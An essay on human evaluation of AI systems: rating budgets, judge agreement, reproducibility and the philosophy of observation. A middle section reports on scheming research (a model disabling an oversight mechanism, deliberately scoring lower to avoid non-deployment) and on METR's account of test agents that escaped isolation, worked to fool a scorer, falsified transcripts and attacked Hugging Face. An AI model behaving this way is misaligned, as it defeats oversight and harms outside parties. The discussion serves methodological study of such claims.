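Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding ratings per item is often more effective than adding items. The table supports this for total variation, but mostly not for accuracy. A further simulation based on the toxicity data used 2,500 ratings in total and a less distorted model. The better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rating per item, but in only 41% with 100 ratings for each of 25 items, although some of the remaining 59% were probably ties. Extra ratings per item made both models' most common labels match the panel's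 more often, which narrowed the gap in accuracy between them.

The designs for total variation also contain very few items. Six conversations are too few to decide whether a chatbot is safe, however many people read them. Such a small sample works in the simulation because the simulation distorts the worse model on every item. A real model may fail only when users mention medication, and six conversations would probably miss that. The 25 items in the accuracy example are hardly better.

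Even for total variation, collecting many ratings per item sometimes had only a small advantage. In the same 2,500-rating simulation, the better model came out ahead in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. Single ratings did well because the worse model's errors were random, whereas model B's errors in the invented example leaned towards the majority view. The recommended design also depends on the statistical method. When the researchers sought the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of ratings per item for total variation was between one and eight on all five datasets. But the measured difference between the models often shrank too, so a narrow interval did not always make the difference easier to detect.

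These simulations all assume that each rating comes from a different judge, but in practice a few people often rate everything. Suppose five judges each rate the same 1,000 items in the worked example. An analyst who ignores which judge gave each rating would calculate a standard error of about 0.023 for the average. It is actually about 0.14, because the judges' differences in strictness contribute a variance of 0.10 / 5 = 0.02, which adding items cannot reduce. Using the same judges for two systems removes constant strictness from the comparison, but not a judge's preference for one system's style.

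Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings with and without tracking which judge gave each rating across items. For the 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people, a test of accuracy with 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.045 with the judges' identities and 0.019 without them. When the worse model was less distorted, the difference was significant with 25,000 ratings if the test ignored identities, but not even with 50,000 if it included them.

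In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation accounted for these batches, the smallest total number of ratings that was sufficient for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only one total in between, 1,000. One rating per comment was best for accuracy in both cases.

But for the chatbot conversations it was 40, although *Forest vs Tree* found one rating best for the same conversations and score. The two papers generate the ratings and the distortion differently, so neither number should be treated as a rule.

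The evidence on both sides comes from simulated studies but mostly concerns different questions. Riley and colleagues wanted a stable ranking of systems by average quality, used expert judges and simulated at most two ratings per item. They cite earlier work in which crowd workers' scores needed at least 15 ratings per item to correlate well with trusted scores. A trustworthy score for every translation requires more ratings than a trustworthy ranking of systems, so this finding is consistent with their advice.

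Evaluators who want to compare average quality should spend most of their budget on new items, divide the work among many judges, and have the same judge rate every system's output for a given input. They still need second ratings for part of the sample to measure agreement. Evaluators who want to know how opinion divides over a reply need many judges for that reply, and enough replies to represent the inputs they care about. When items are scarce, as with 20 difficult cases that took a specialist months to write, extra judges may be the only thing left to spend the budget on.

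### What happened when other teams tried to repeat evaluations

A simulated repeat draws on the same pool of ratings, so it keeps the same instructions, software and recruitment. Another research team repeating the study has to rebuild these from the published description. ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz and Ehud Reiter, set out to repeat human evaluations in this way with a network of partner laboratories. The evaluations came from natural language processing, the field that studies systems such as translators, summarisers and chatbots.

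*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson, Reiter and Mille, 2023) reviewed five years of papers and estimated that only about 5% of human evaluations could be repeated from public information without a prohibitive obstacle, such as cost. With help from the original researchers, the figure rose to about 20%. The reviewed papers predate today's chatbots, and reporting may have improved since.

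*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), a companion paper from the project, reports that only 13% of the papers the team considered had low enough barriers and enough obtainable information for an experiment to be repeated. Nearly all the experiments the team then selected had flaws that made an exact repeat of doubtful value. So the team instead corrected and standardised each experiment, then had two laboratories run the new version independently. The two results can be compared fairly with each other, but a difference from the original result may come from the corrections.

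*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes experiments in which the software loaded the wrong system's outputs, researchers excluded participants without a rule fixed in advance, or the published numbers did not match the data. A high kappa would not reveal any of these problems, since judges can agree perfectly even when, for example, the outputs came from the wrong system.

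The ReproNLP shared tasks, which grew out of a series called ReproGen that began in 2021, invite research groups to repeat published evaluations and report the results in a common format. One of their measures of how closely results match is an adjusted coefficient of variation:

$$CV^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, including the original, $m$ is their mean and $s^*$ is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. With two scores, $CV^*$ is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean. Suppose a system scored 4.0 on a 1-to-5 scale originally and 3.5 in the repeat. Researchers first shift the scale to start at zero, so the scores become 3.0 and 2.5, which gives a $CV^*$ of about 18. Two identical scores would give 0.

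The shared tasks also compare whole sets of scores, individual labels and conclusions, because these can give different answers about whether a result repeats. For example, two nearly equal systems can swap ranks when their scores change by only a few hundredths of a point.

The 2023 review found that, where repeats had been possible, both the scores and the conclusions they supported matched poorly. Pandita and colleagues cite this result as a reason to plan for disagreement between judges. Repeats can also fail for reasons other than human judgement. Pandita and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce eight papers from a 2021 conference, which had a success rate of only 25% even though the papers' code had been shared.

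A failed repeat doesn't show which result was wrong. If the original study used five judges and the repeat used five others, we would expect some difference given the variances in the worked example, even if both studies were run perfectly. A repeat is more informative when the original paper gives the uncertainty due to both judges and items, because we can then check whether the new result falls outside the expected range.

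Authors can make a repeat easier by filling in the *Human Evaluation Datasheet*, a standard questionnaire by Shimorina and Belz (2022). It asks for:

- the system's task, and the kinds of input and output
- how many outputs the judges saw, how the researchers selected them, and the statistical power of the sample
- how many judges took part, who they were, and how the researchers recruited and trained them
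- the rating interface, the quality checks, and the conditions in which the judges worked
- each criterion's name and definition, the exact question put to the judges, and the scale
- how the researchers combined the ratings, tested for differences and measured agreement between judges and with themselves
- ethical approval and the handling of personal data

The exact wording of the question put to judges is especially useful, because two teams can both report "fluency" when one asked whether a text was grammatical and the other whether it was pleasant to read. Authors should also give the model version and the dates.

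Readers can't tell from a completed datasheet that the software loaded the wrong outputs, because the authors would describe the outputs they meant to use. Other researchers can find such errors only if the authors also publish the outputs as the judges saw them, along with every individual rating and an anonymous code for each judge. Researchers also need these codes to estimate each judge's severity, split the variance and avoid p-values that are too small, as in the 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues.

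## Which judgements do people agree on, and which not?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, agreement between judges ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance. It depended a lot on what the judges had to decide.

*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models with multiple-choice questions about Indian artefacts, such as which of four materials did not yet exist when an object was made. A program marked the answers, and two of the authors checked a sample. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three professional annotators rated how much of the meaning had survived. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what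 had produced it. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026), six people scored practice consultations between a doctor and a patient for naturalness, fluency and coherence.

The table sets these results beside figures from studies described earlier.

| Study | What the judges decided | Judges | Items | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
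| Ranjan and colleagues | Is a multiple-choice answer right? | Two of the authors | 10% of the models' answers | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 |
| Burkert and colleagues | How much meaning survived translation? | Three professional annotators | 300 translations there and back | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.69 |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | Does a medical answer meet a criterion? | 186 physicians, about two per item | 29,511 responses | Disagreement rate | 22.5% |
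| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better? | Experts in the occupation | 220 tasks | Percent agreement | 71% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Which chatbot reply is better? | At least two people per pair | 761 pairs | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Which passage is better written? | 28 trained readers; 516 general readers | Passages in the style of 50 authors | Kappa | 0.41; 0.08 |
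| Chi and colleagues | Does a reply endorse the user's account? | Two raters from a counselling programme | 60 replies | Kappa | 0.40 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Is a text offensive? | 16 crowd workers | 50 texts written by people | Percent agreement | 68.3% |
| Bonzi and colleagues | Is a dialogue natural, fluent, coherent? | Six people without medical training, two per dialogue | 12 dialogues | ICC | 0.13, −0.13, −0.04 |

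The statistics in the last column measure different things, so they can't be ranked directly. If two experts choose between two pieces of work, and each piece wins about half the time, they will agree on about 50% of the pairs by chance. The 71% in *GDPval* then corresponds to a kappa of (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42, which is almost the same as the trained readers' 0.41 for writing quality. The conversion would be different if the experts could also declare a tie.

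For the physicians, converting the disagreement rate to kappa depends on how often they marked a criterion as met. A disagreement rate of 22.5% gives a kappa of 0.55 if half the labels were "met" but only 0.30 if four fifths were, because kappa falls when one label dominates. Alpha can count near misses on a scale as partial agreement, as it probably does for the translation ratings, and the ICC depends on how much the items differ in quality.

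Some of the highest published figures don't measure agreement between people. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.4% agreement between trained annotators and an automated judge on 3,864 yes-or-no criteria. The model whose answers they marked met roughly 70% of the criteria, so chance agreement would be about 58% and kappa about 0.89. That is a good result for the automated judge, but the reliability study gives no figure for how often two of the annotators would have agreed.

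### Answers with a key

The kappa of 0.92 comes from a task that left the judges very little to decide. Each model response was an ordering, such as "A, C, B, D", and the answer key contained the correct one. Ranjan and colleagues write that the two authors marked whether the program had scored each response correctly. But they also report a kappa of about 0.85 between each author and the program, which makes sense only if the authors and the program labelled the same thing, presumably whether the model's answer was right.

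For this check, the two authors marked answers against a key based on museum records, so neither had to date an artefact. If the records gave the wrong period for a sculpture, both would have agreed on the wrong mark. The team had already removed artefacts with ambiguous or disputed dates, which made the key more trustworthy but the questions less like those curators find difficult.

Burkert and colleagues made a similar choice for another part of their benchmark, in which models decide whether sentences are grammatical. They included only languages whose educated speakers should broadly agree about grammar, and left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. They acknowledge that this introduces bias. Excluding such cases is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but high agreement on the remaining items is little evidence of how much people would agree on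 the excluded ones.

Explaining a wrong answer takes more interpretation than spotting one. Ranjan and colleagues also sorted 96 of GPT-4o's errors by cause, attributing 60 to poor reasoning about time, 28 to missing knowledge and eight to misreading the image. They give no agreement figure with this result. A second reader might well classify some errors differently, because when a model puts four objects in the wrong order, the cause could be a bad comparison or missing knowledge of one object's age.

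### Experts comparing work and applying criteria

The experts in *GDPval* disagreed on 29% of comparisons, even though they knew the occupation, saw the original request and its reference files, spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison and wrote detailed reasons for their choices.

Careful experts can disagree about which of two good reports is better, because one accountant may care more about a missing footnote and another about a confusing layout. The question requires them to combine all such considerations into one choice but doesn't specify how to weigh them. This disagreement matters less for estimating a model's overall win rate, where many individual preferences partly cancel out, than for deciding whether a particular report is fit to send to a client.

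OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. *GDPval* describes this as only 5% below the experts' agreement with each other. The gap is larger after correcting for chance. On the same assumptions as before, kappa is 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts, so the grader's kappa is about three quarters of the experts'.

Physicians in HealthBench answered a narrower question: whether a response met a written criterion. They did not have to weigh its strengths against each other. Even so, more than a fifth of these verdicts conflicted. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses how much of the variation came from particular physicians and criteria, but 81.8% of the variance remained unexplained. This figure did not change when the analysis allowed for physicians interpreting the same criterion differently.

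The disagreement therefore seems to depend more on the particular case than on a few strict physicians or badly written criteria. But no physician evaluated the same case twice, so we can't tell whether two physicians who disagreed had a lasting difference of opinion or whether one of them would have changed the verdict the next day.

The HealthBench figure also covers only a small part of the benchmark. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The physicians' labels cover only 34 criteria, which many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's search summaries, and 85% of the criteria it applied had been written for a single conversation. Its check of the automated grader against physicians included none of these. Physicians may agree more about a specific criterion such as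 "mentions that the rash could be measles" than about a general one such as "expresses appropriate uncertainty", but we can't determine this from the 22.5% figure.

### Preferences, then and now

Agreement about which reply is better was already low in 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had trained chatbots on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI) reported that the people who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had supplied none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic) found that crowd workers agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

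OpenAI screened its contractors, partly by whether their labels matched the researchers', and gave them detailed instructions, while Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but Anthropic's figure also compares two different kinds of judge, who would probably disagree more than members of one trained group.

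The experts in *GDPval* spent an hour on each comparison but agreed no more often than OpenAI's contractors had three years earlier. Agreement can fall as AI systems improve, even if the judges are just as good, so this result doesn't show that expertise is useless for this kind of judgement. An early chatbot often produced one sensible reply and one that ignored the question, and nearly anyone could choose between them. When both outputs are competent, the remaining differences are more often matters of taste or priority.

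People do not clearly agree more about harm than about general preferences. In the table, agreement about offensiveness is slightly lower than in *GDPval*, although Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately used disputed texts. People often need to imagine who will read an output to judge whether it is harmful. A joke about a diet may be harmless to most readers but dangerous to somebody with an eating disorder, and a judge who has met such a person may label it differently from one who hasn't.

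### Overall impressions of language

The lowest values in the table come from the French consultations. Some were recordings of medical students practising for an exam, and others were AI-generated. Six people each scored four dialogues from 1 to 5, and every dialogue had two scores for each quality. Two scores of the same dialogue differed about as much as two scores of different dialogues.

Bonzi and colleagues attribute the low agreement to language quality being subjective. That is plausible, because a judge could call a dialogue natural for its hesitations or unnatural for its polite phrases. But the sample is too small to show that people can't agree on language quality. With 12 dialogues and two scores each, the 95% interval around an ICC of 0.13 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6. The dialogues may also have been similar in quality, which would lower the ICC even if the judges were careful.

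Another of their results shows how unstable such small samples can be. For coherence, the average human score correlated at 0.76 with an automated judge's score, although the ICC between the humans was −0.04. If the human scores contained no consistent information, they could correlate with the automated judge's only by luck. The rank correlation was 0.45, so one or two dialogues with extreme scores may have produced much of the 0.76.

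Burkert and colleagues also asked about language, but they asked a much more specific question and obtained an alpha of 0.69. For nearly every sentence, they wrote down the meaning that the translation had to preserve. A score of 5 meant that this meaning was intact, 3 that part of it was, and 1 that it was missing or reversed. If "raining cats and dogs" was translated as "raining heavily", the annotator could give it a 5 without considering whether it was as lively as the original. For the hardest sentences, the researchers provided sample translations for each of these scores.

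The instructions probably helped, but so did the material. The 300 translations came from languages as different as German and Fijian, and the models' abilities vary enormously between them. Annotators can easily agree that one translation is perfect and another is nonsense. With the same instructions, they might have reached a lower alpha on 300 good German translations.

### Has anybody tested what raises agreement?

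In these studies, judges tend to agree more when they have a standard to check against, a narrow question and relevant training. Most of the comparisons don't separate the effects of these three factors. For example, the two authors who checked multiple-choice answers had an answer key, a yes-or-no question and close knowledge of the task, while the people who scored French consultations had none of these.

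Randomised comparisons are more informative. Röttger and colleagues asked different groups of people to label the same tweets for hate speech. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.20 in the group that gave its own views and 0.78 in the group that followed detailed rules. Easier material can't explain this gap, so it is strong evidence that instructions can raise agreement. However, people wrote the tweets, and the effect might be smaller for long AI answers. The higher agreement also doesn't show that the rules captured what people mean by hate speech.

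The evidence on training is weaker. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained readers agreed with each other much more than general readers did, but the trained readers had chosen to study creative writing and may have had similar tastes before they began. Clark and colleagues compared several forms of training, but mainly to test whether it helped judges recognise AI writing. Changing the scale seems to matter less than changing the instructions, since the students in Li and colleagues' study were similarly reliable on all three scales.

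An evaluator can run a similar experiment cheaply. Suppose 20 people judge the same 100 replies, and a coin toss decides whether each person gets the question "Is this reply safe?" or a list of specific dangers to look for. If agreement is much higher in the second group, the wording caused the difference. The evaluator should then check whether the list made judges overlook dangers it doesn't mention.

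### What was the system trying to do?

Some of the most serious claims about AI are about why a system produced an output, as well as the output itself. For example, people might claim that a system deceived a user, schemed against its developer, or behaved well because it knew it was being tested. These claims usually have no answer key, and a single transcript may fit several explanations.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines the evidence for scheming, which it describes as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The paper points out that this can involve several separate claims: that the system has a goal people would not want it to have, pursues it without being told to, knows that people would object, and hides what it is doing. The system may also know that it is an AI that people can retrain, and try to influence the retraining.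 Two judges could agree about everything a system did and still disagree about whether it was scheming, if only one of them requires evidence of concealment.

Existing results give little reason to expect high agreement on labels such as "scheming". Judges in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues often disagreed about which techniques somebody was using to influence a teenager, and many judges in the study by Popp and colleagues found honesty hard to judge. Neither study asked about scheming, so auditors who use this label need to measure agreement themselves.

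Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". We can't tell from this anecdote whether she had invented a name for the swan, as an excited observer might think, or had signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird.

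The researchers were poorly placed to settle such questions. The Gardners had raised Washoe like a child. Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, called herself Koko's mother, and collaborators accused her of selecting impressive stories for the press. Researchers often interpreted signs as they watched and wrote down the best examples, without working out how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance.

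The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language. He recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted the signs, but when he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive request for an orange, with no evidence of grammar. Terrace proposed a simpler explanation: the apes had learnt to keep signing until somebody gave them what they wanted.

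Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The model then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. A judge who sees only the last step may call this scheming, while one who has also read the instructions may think the model was following them too literally.

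In other experiments, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20–30% of the time. Some people have interpreted the omission as an attempt to deceive. The written reasoning may instead be an incomplete record of what affected the answer, without any intent to hide the hint.

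Summerfield and colleagues recommend relying less on anecdotes, using proper control conditions, stating theories more clearly and avoiding unwarranted mentalistic language. In studies with human judges, researchers would report how many of all the transcripts, including the uneventful ones, contained the behaviour. They would show judges transcripts with and without the conflicting goal, unlabelled and in random order, and decide beforehand how to distinguish scheming from confusion or obedience. They could write "the model overwrote the shutdown command in 12 of 100 runs" before debating whether it wanted to survive.

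Researchers who study scheming can fairly reply that one clear case is enough to show that a system can do something, though not how often it does it. Summerfield and colleagues themselves distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to behave in a certain way, so their criticism is strongest against claims about propensity. But an anecdote establishes a capability only if it excludes simpler explanations, which the anecdote about Washoe and the swan did not do.

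Another reply is that AI systems are much easier to study than apes. Researchers can run the same test a thousand times, record every word of the output and change one sentence of the instructions. Some of the criticised experiments did include a comparison. In one, a model did worse at mathematics after reading that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment than it did without that information. This is good evidence that the information affected its score, but not yet that the model wanted to be deployed. Researchers could also tell it that a high score would lead to deployment, and see whether its score recovers.

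Models also often write out their reasoning, which apes could not do. In the 2024 paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues consider the models' transcripts generally very clear evidence that the models understood they were scheming. Summerfield and colleagues respond that researchers dispute whether such text reveals how a model reached its answer. The experiments with hints support this caution, but mainly show that written reasoning can leave things out. When a model writes a plan to mislead its manager and then carries it out, the plan is still useful evidence because it predicted the behaviour.

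Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems may scheme and that the consequences could be severe, which is why they want better evidence. The disagreement is largely about how much to infer from the existing experiments, and careful labelling would help settle it.

### How METR inferred a motive

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

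METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

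The three investigators did not have time to read all the transcripts closely. Even if they had read for ten hours a day for all six days, they would have had about eight minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A model that sorted the messages was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories.

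The finding about motive has better support than these conditions might suggest, because it doesn't depend only on what the agents wrote about themselves. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents' mistaken belief explains effort that would otherwise have been pointless.

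Caution is still needed because the seven hundred agents may not have shared a motive, and some may have joined mainly because other agents assigned them work. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, a problem that people judging essays don't usually face. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

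The investigators also misread "PHASEONE", an important term in the agents' messages, at first. They thought it meant a phase of a project, and discovered only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If all three readers shared this mistake, their agreement would not have exposed it. The investigators corrected it through further contact with OpenAI, which knew more about the incident but also had an interest in how the report described it.

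OpenAI supplied the data, could remove confidential information and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that wanting to encourage other companies to invite investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. The datasets also lacked a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

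METR's opening summary doesn't report how often the investigators agreed about the agents' motives. They could measure this fairly easily with a sample. For another question, METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. Two readers could take a similar sample of agents that joined the attack and independently label each one's main aim as understanding the scorer, stealing answers, helping other agents or unclear. If both chose "understanding the scorer" for most of the same agents, the finding about motive would rest on more than a shared overall impression. If they often disagreed, METR would have less reason to say why the agents acted as they did, though it could still describe what they did.

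## What have philosophers required of a report of observation?

People who watch a man run for a bus will agree that he is running, but may disagree about whether he is late for work. In the twentieth century, philosophers of science tried to explain why a statement like "he is running" is so much easier to settle. They wanted scientific theories to rest on evidence that anyone could check, so they needed to identify observation reports, which are statements that people can accept or reject on the spot.

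Around 1932, the members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to base knowledge on experience, disagreed about what a report of observation should look like. In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine (1969) describes three proposals. Some members wanted reports of sense impressions, and others wanted simple statements about the world, such as "A red cube is standing on the table." Otto Neurath wanted to include the observer, as in "Otto now sees a red cube on the table." Quine writes that there seemed to be no objective way to choose between them. Later definitions focus less on what a report is about and more on who can decide whether it is true, in what situation and how quickly.

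### What one person can decide by looking

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, defines observability as a relation between a predicate (a word such as "red" that ascribes a property) and a person. The predicate is observable for that person if, in suitable circumstances, they can decide from a few observations whether it applies to a given thing. They don't have to be certain, only confident enough to accept or reject the sentence that applies the predicate to the thing. Carnap thinks we can never completely verify a statement about the world, because even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endless predictions about further tests.

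For example, "red" is observable for someone with normal colour vision, who only has to glance at a nearby spot in good light, but not for a colour-blind person. The strength of an electric field isn't observable for anyone, because we would first need many observations to check that the objects in front of us were the right instruments. When Carnap calls a predicate observable without saying for whom, he means observable for the people who use the language.

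Carnap admits that his definition is vague. People decide some sentences more quickly than others, and no exact number of observations separates "few" from "many". He therefore draws an arbitrary line. He also thinks no general rule determines how much evidence a person needs before accepting a sentence, although someone looking at a white object on a table has almost no choice about whether to accept a sentence describing it.

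Scientists can still use predicates that are not observable if they connect them to ones that are. Carnap does this with sentences of the form

$$Q_1 \supset (Q_3 \equiv Q_2)$$

In his example, $Q_1$ means that someone has put a mercury thermometer in a liquid and stirred until the mercury stopped moving, $Q_2$ means that the mercury is at the 100 mark, and $Q_3$ means that the liquid is at 100°. The whole sentence means that, if $Q_1$ is met, the liquid is at 100° if and only if the mercury is at the mark. If someone reads the thermometer before the mercury stops moving, $Q_1$ isn't met, so the reading doesn't settle the temperature.

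Researchers can't always set up a test when they want to. Suppose physicians notice that some patients with a certain disease develop a symptom and others don't. They might want to know whether a healthy person is disposed to develop it, but if they can't produce the disease, they can only wait to see whether the person catches it. Carnap calls such a disposition confirmable but not testable. It would become testable if physicians discovered that everyone who develops the symptom has a distinctive property of the blood that the other patients lack.

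### Quick, unanimous and relevant decisions

Carnap's definition can be met by a single person whom nobody else agrees with. In 1958, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend proposed a definition that requires agreement. Olczyk (1988), in *On Feyerabend's Pragmatic Theory of Observation*, quotes it at length. Feyerabend describes an observation language by a class of observers $C$, a class of simple sentences $A$, a class of situations $S$ and two functions. The function $F$ links each sentence to the steps by which an observer decides it, and $R$ links situations to the acceptance or rejection of a sentence. The language must meet four conditions:

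- **Decidability:** for every sentence there is an appropriate situation in which each observer will end up accepting or rejecting it.
- **Quick decidability:** the observers reach their decision fairly quickly.
- **Unanimity:** if one observer accepts the sentence, nearly all of them do, and the same goes for rejection.
- **Relevance:** the situation helps to cause the decision, which must not depend only on the sentence or on the observer's internal state.

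"It is raining" meets these conditions for English speakers with normal eyesight who are standing at a window in daylight. The last condition rules out agreement that has nothing to do with the weather. If a host asks his guests whether it is raining and they all say yes out of politeness, their answers are quick and unanimous but are not evidence of rain. We could check by asking them again on a dry day.

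Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) bases these conditions on the idea that a sentence counts as an observation sentence because of how the observer comes to produce it, which doesn't determine what the sentence means. He compares people with measuring instruments. Someone who sees a voltmeter's needle move can't tell that it indicates voltage without a theory of electricity. A new theory can also change what we think an instrument has measured. Chemists who believed that burning involved a substance called phlogiston treated the weights of a material before and after burning as a measure of the phlogiston it had gained or lost. Later chemists interpreted the same weighings differently. Feyerabend thinks we should be equally willing to reinterpret what human observers report.

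Oberdan (1990), in *Positivism and the Pragmatic Theory of Observation*, calls this essay the most influential critique of the Vienna Circle's account of observation. But Feyerabend had found the essay's main ideas in the Circle's own early writings, especially Carnap's.

Olczyk objects that Feyerabend's definition is circular, because Feyerabend uses situations to define observation sentences and then uses observers' responses, including their sentences, to identify the situations they can observe. Olczyk also argues that Feyerabend cannot separate observers' behaviour from theory as cleanly as he claims. For instance, we need some theory of speech sounds to decide that two people with different accents have said the same sentence.

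The charge of circularity seems answerable in ordinary cases. An experimenter can switch a lamp on and off, record when it was on, and check whether people's answers to "Is the lamp on?" match the record. Olczyk's point about theory is harder to answer, but it may matter little in practice. We can use a theory of speech sounds to help count people's answers without favouring either side in a dispute about electricity.

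Grover Maxwell proposed a similar definition in a 1962 essay, "The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities". His observation sentences are a kind of "quickly decidable" sentence, meaning a sentence about a particular thing that a reliable and reasonably sophisticated language user can very quickly decide whether to assert or deny when reporting on a current situation. Maxwell wanted to show that we can infer nothing about what exists from the limits of observation. We can look at something through a window, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope or a strong one, and he saw no natural point in this series at which observing stops. Where people draw the line depends on their bodies, their knowledge and the instruments they have.

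### Agreement among witnesses

Quine reached his definition by correcting simpler ones. He began with the idea that a sentence is an observation sentence if our verdict on it depends only on our sensory stimulation at the time. But nobody can give a verdict on "It's raining" without having learnt what the words mean. He therefore considered letting the verdict also depend on whatever stored information we need to understand the sentence. This would require a boundary between knowing what a sentence means and knowing other facts, and Quine had long argued that no such boundary exists.

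He solved this by defining an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation, whatever their past experience. "He's a bachelor" fails this test because two people can look at the same man and give different answers if only one of them knows him.

The community can be large or small. Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) gives the example "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping", which chemists can settle by smell. Other people in the room might agree only that something smells of rotten eggs. The sentence is therefore an observation sentence among the chemists but not among everyone present.

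Quine changed his position several times on whether a sentence can be more or less observational. *Observation Sentences Revisited* (Kemp, 2022) notes that Quine treated it as a matter of degree in *Word and Object* (1960), as all-or-nothing in 1992, as a matter of degree again in 1993 and as all-or-nothing in 1996. Even in 1992, he accepted that the category has vague edges. For example, someone who has always recognised swans at once may hesitate on meeting a black one.

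In *Word and Object*, Quine also set a limit, which he called the modulus, on how long a stimulation can last. The range of stimulations that would make someone accept or reject a sentence is then specified for a particular speaker, at a particular date, and up to a stated number of seconds. The choice of limit can matter a great deal. For example, people can see whether the hour hand of a clock is moving if they watch it for an hour, but not if they watch it for two seconds.

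| | Who observes | In what situation | How quickly | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap | A given person | Suitable circumstances, such as good light | After a few observations | Nobody else |
| Feyerabend | A class of observers | One appropriate to the sentence | Fairly quickly | Nearly all the observers |
| Maxwell | A reliable, reasonably sophisticated language user | One that is happening now | Very quickly | No explicit requirement |
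| Quine | Speakers of a language, or a smaller community | An occasion that they witness | On the spot | All or nearly all of them |

On each of these definitions, it is incomplete to call a sentence observational without indicating for whom and in what circumstances.

### The problem of shared stimulation

Quine's 1969 definition requires different people to receive the same stimulation, and this caused him trouble for decades. He used "stimulation" to mean the set of sensory receptors triggered in a person's body on some occasion. Two people share no receptors, and we can't assume that their receptors are laid out alike. Taken literally, the definition therefore never applies to two people.

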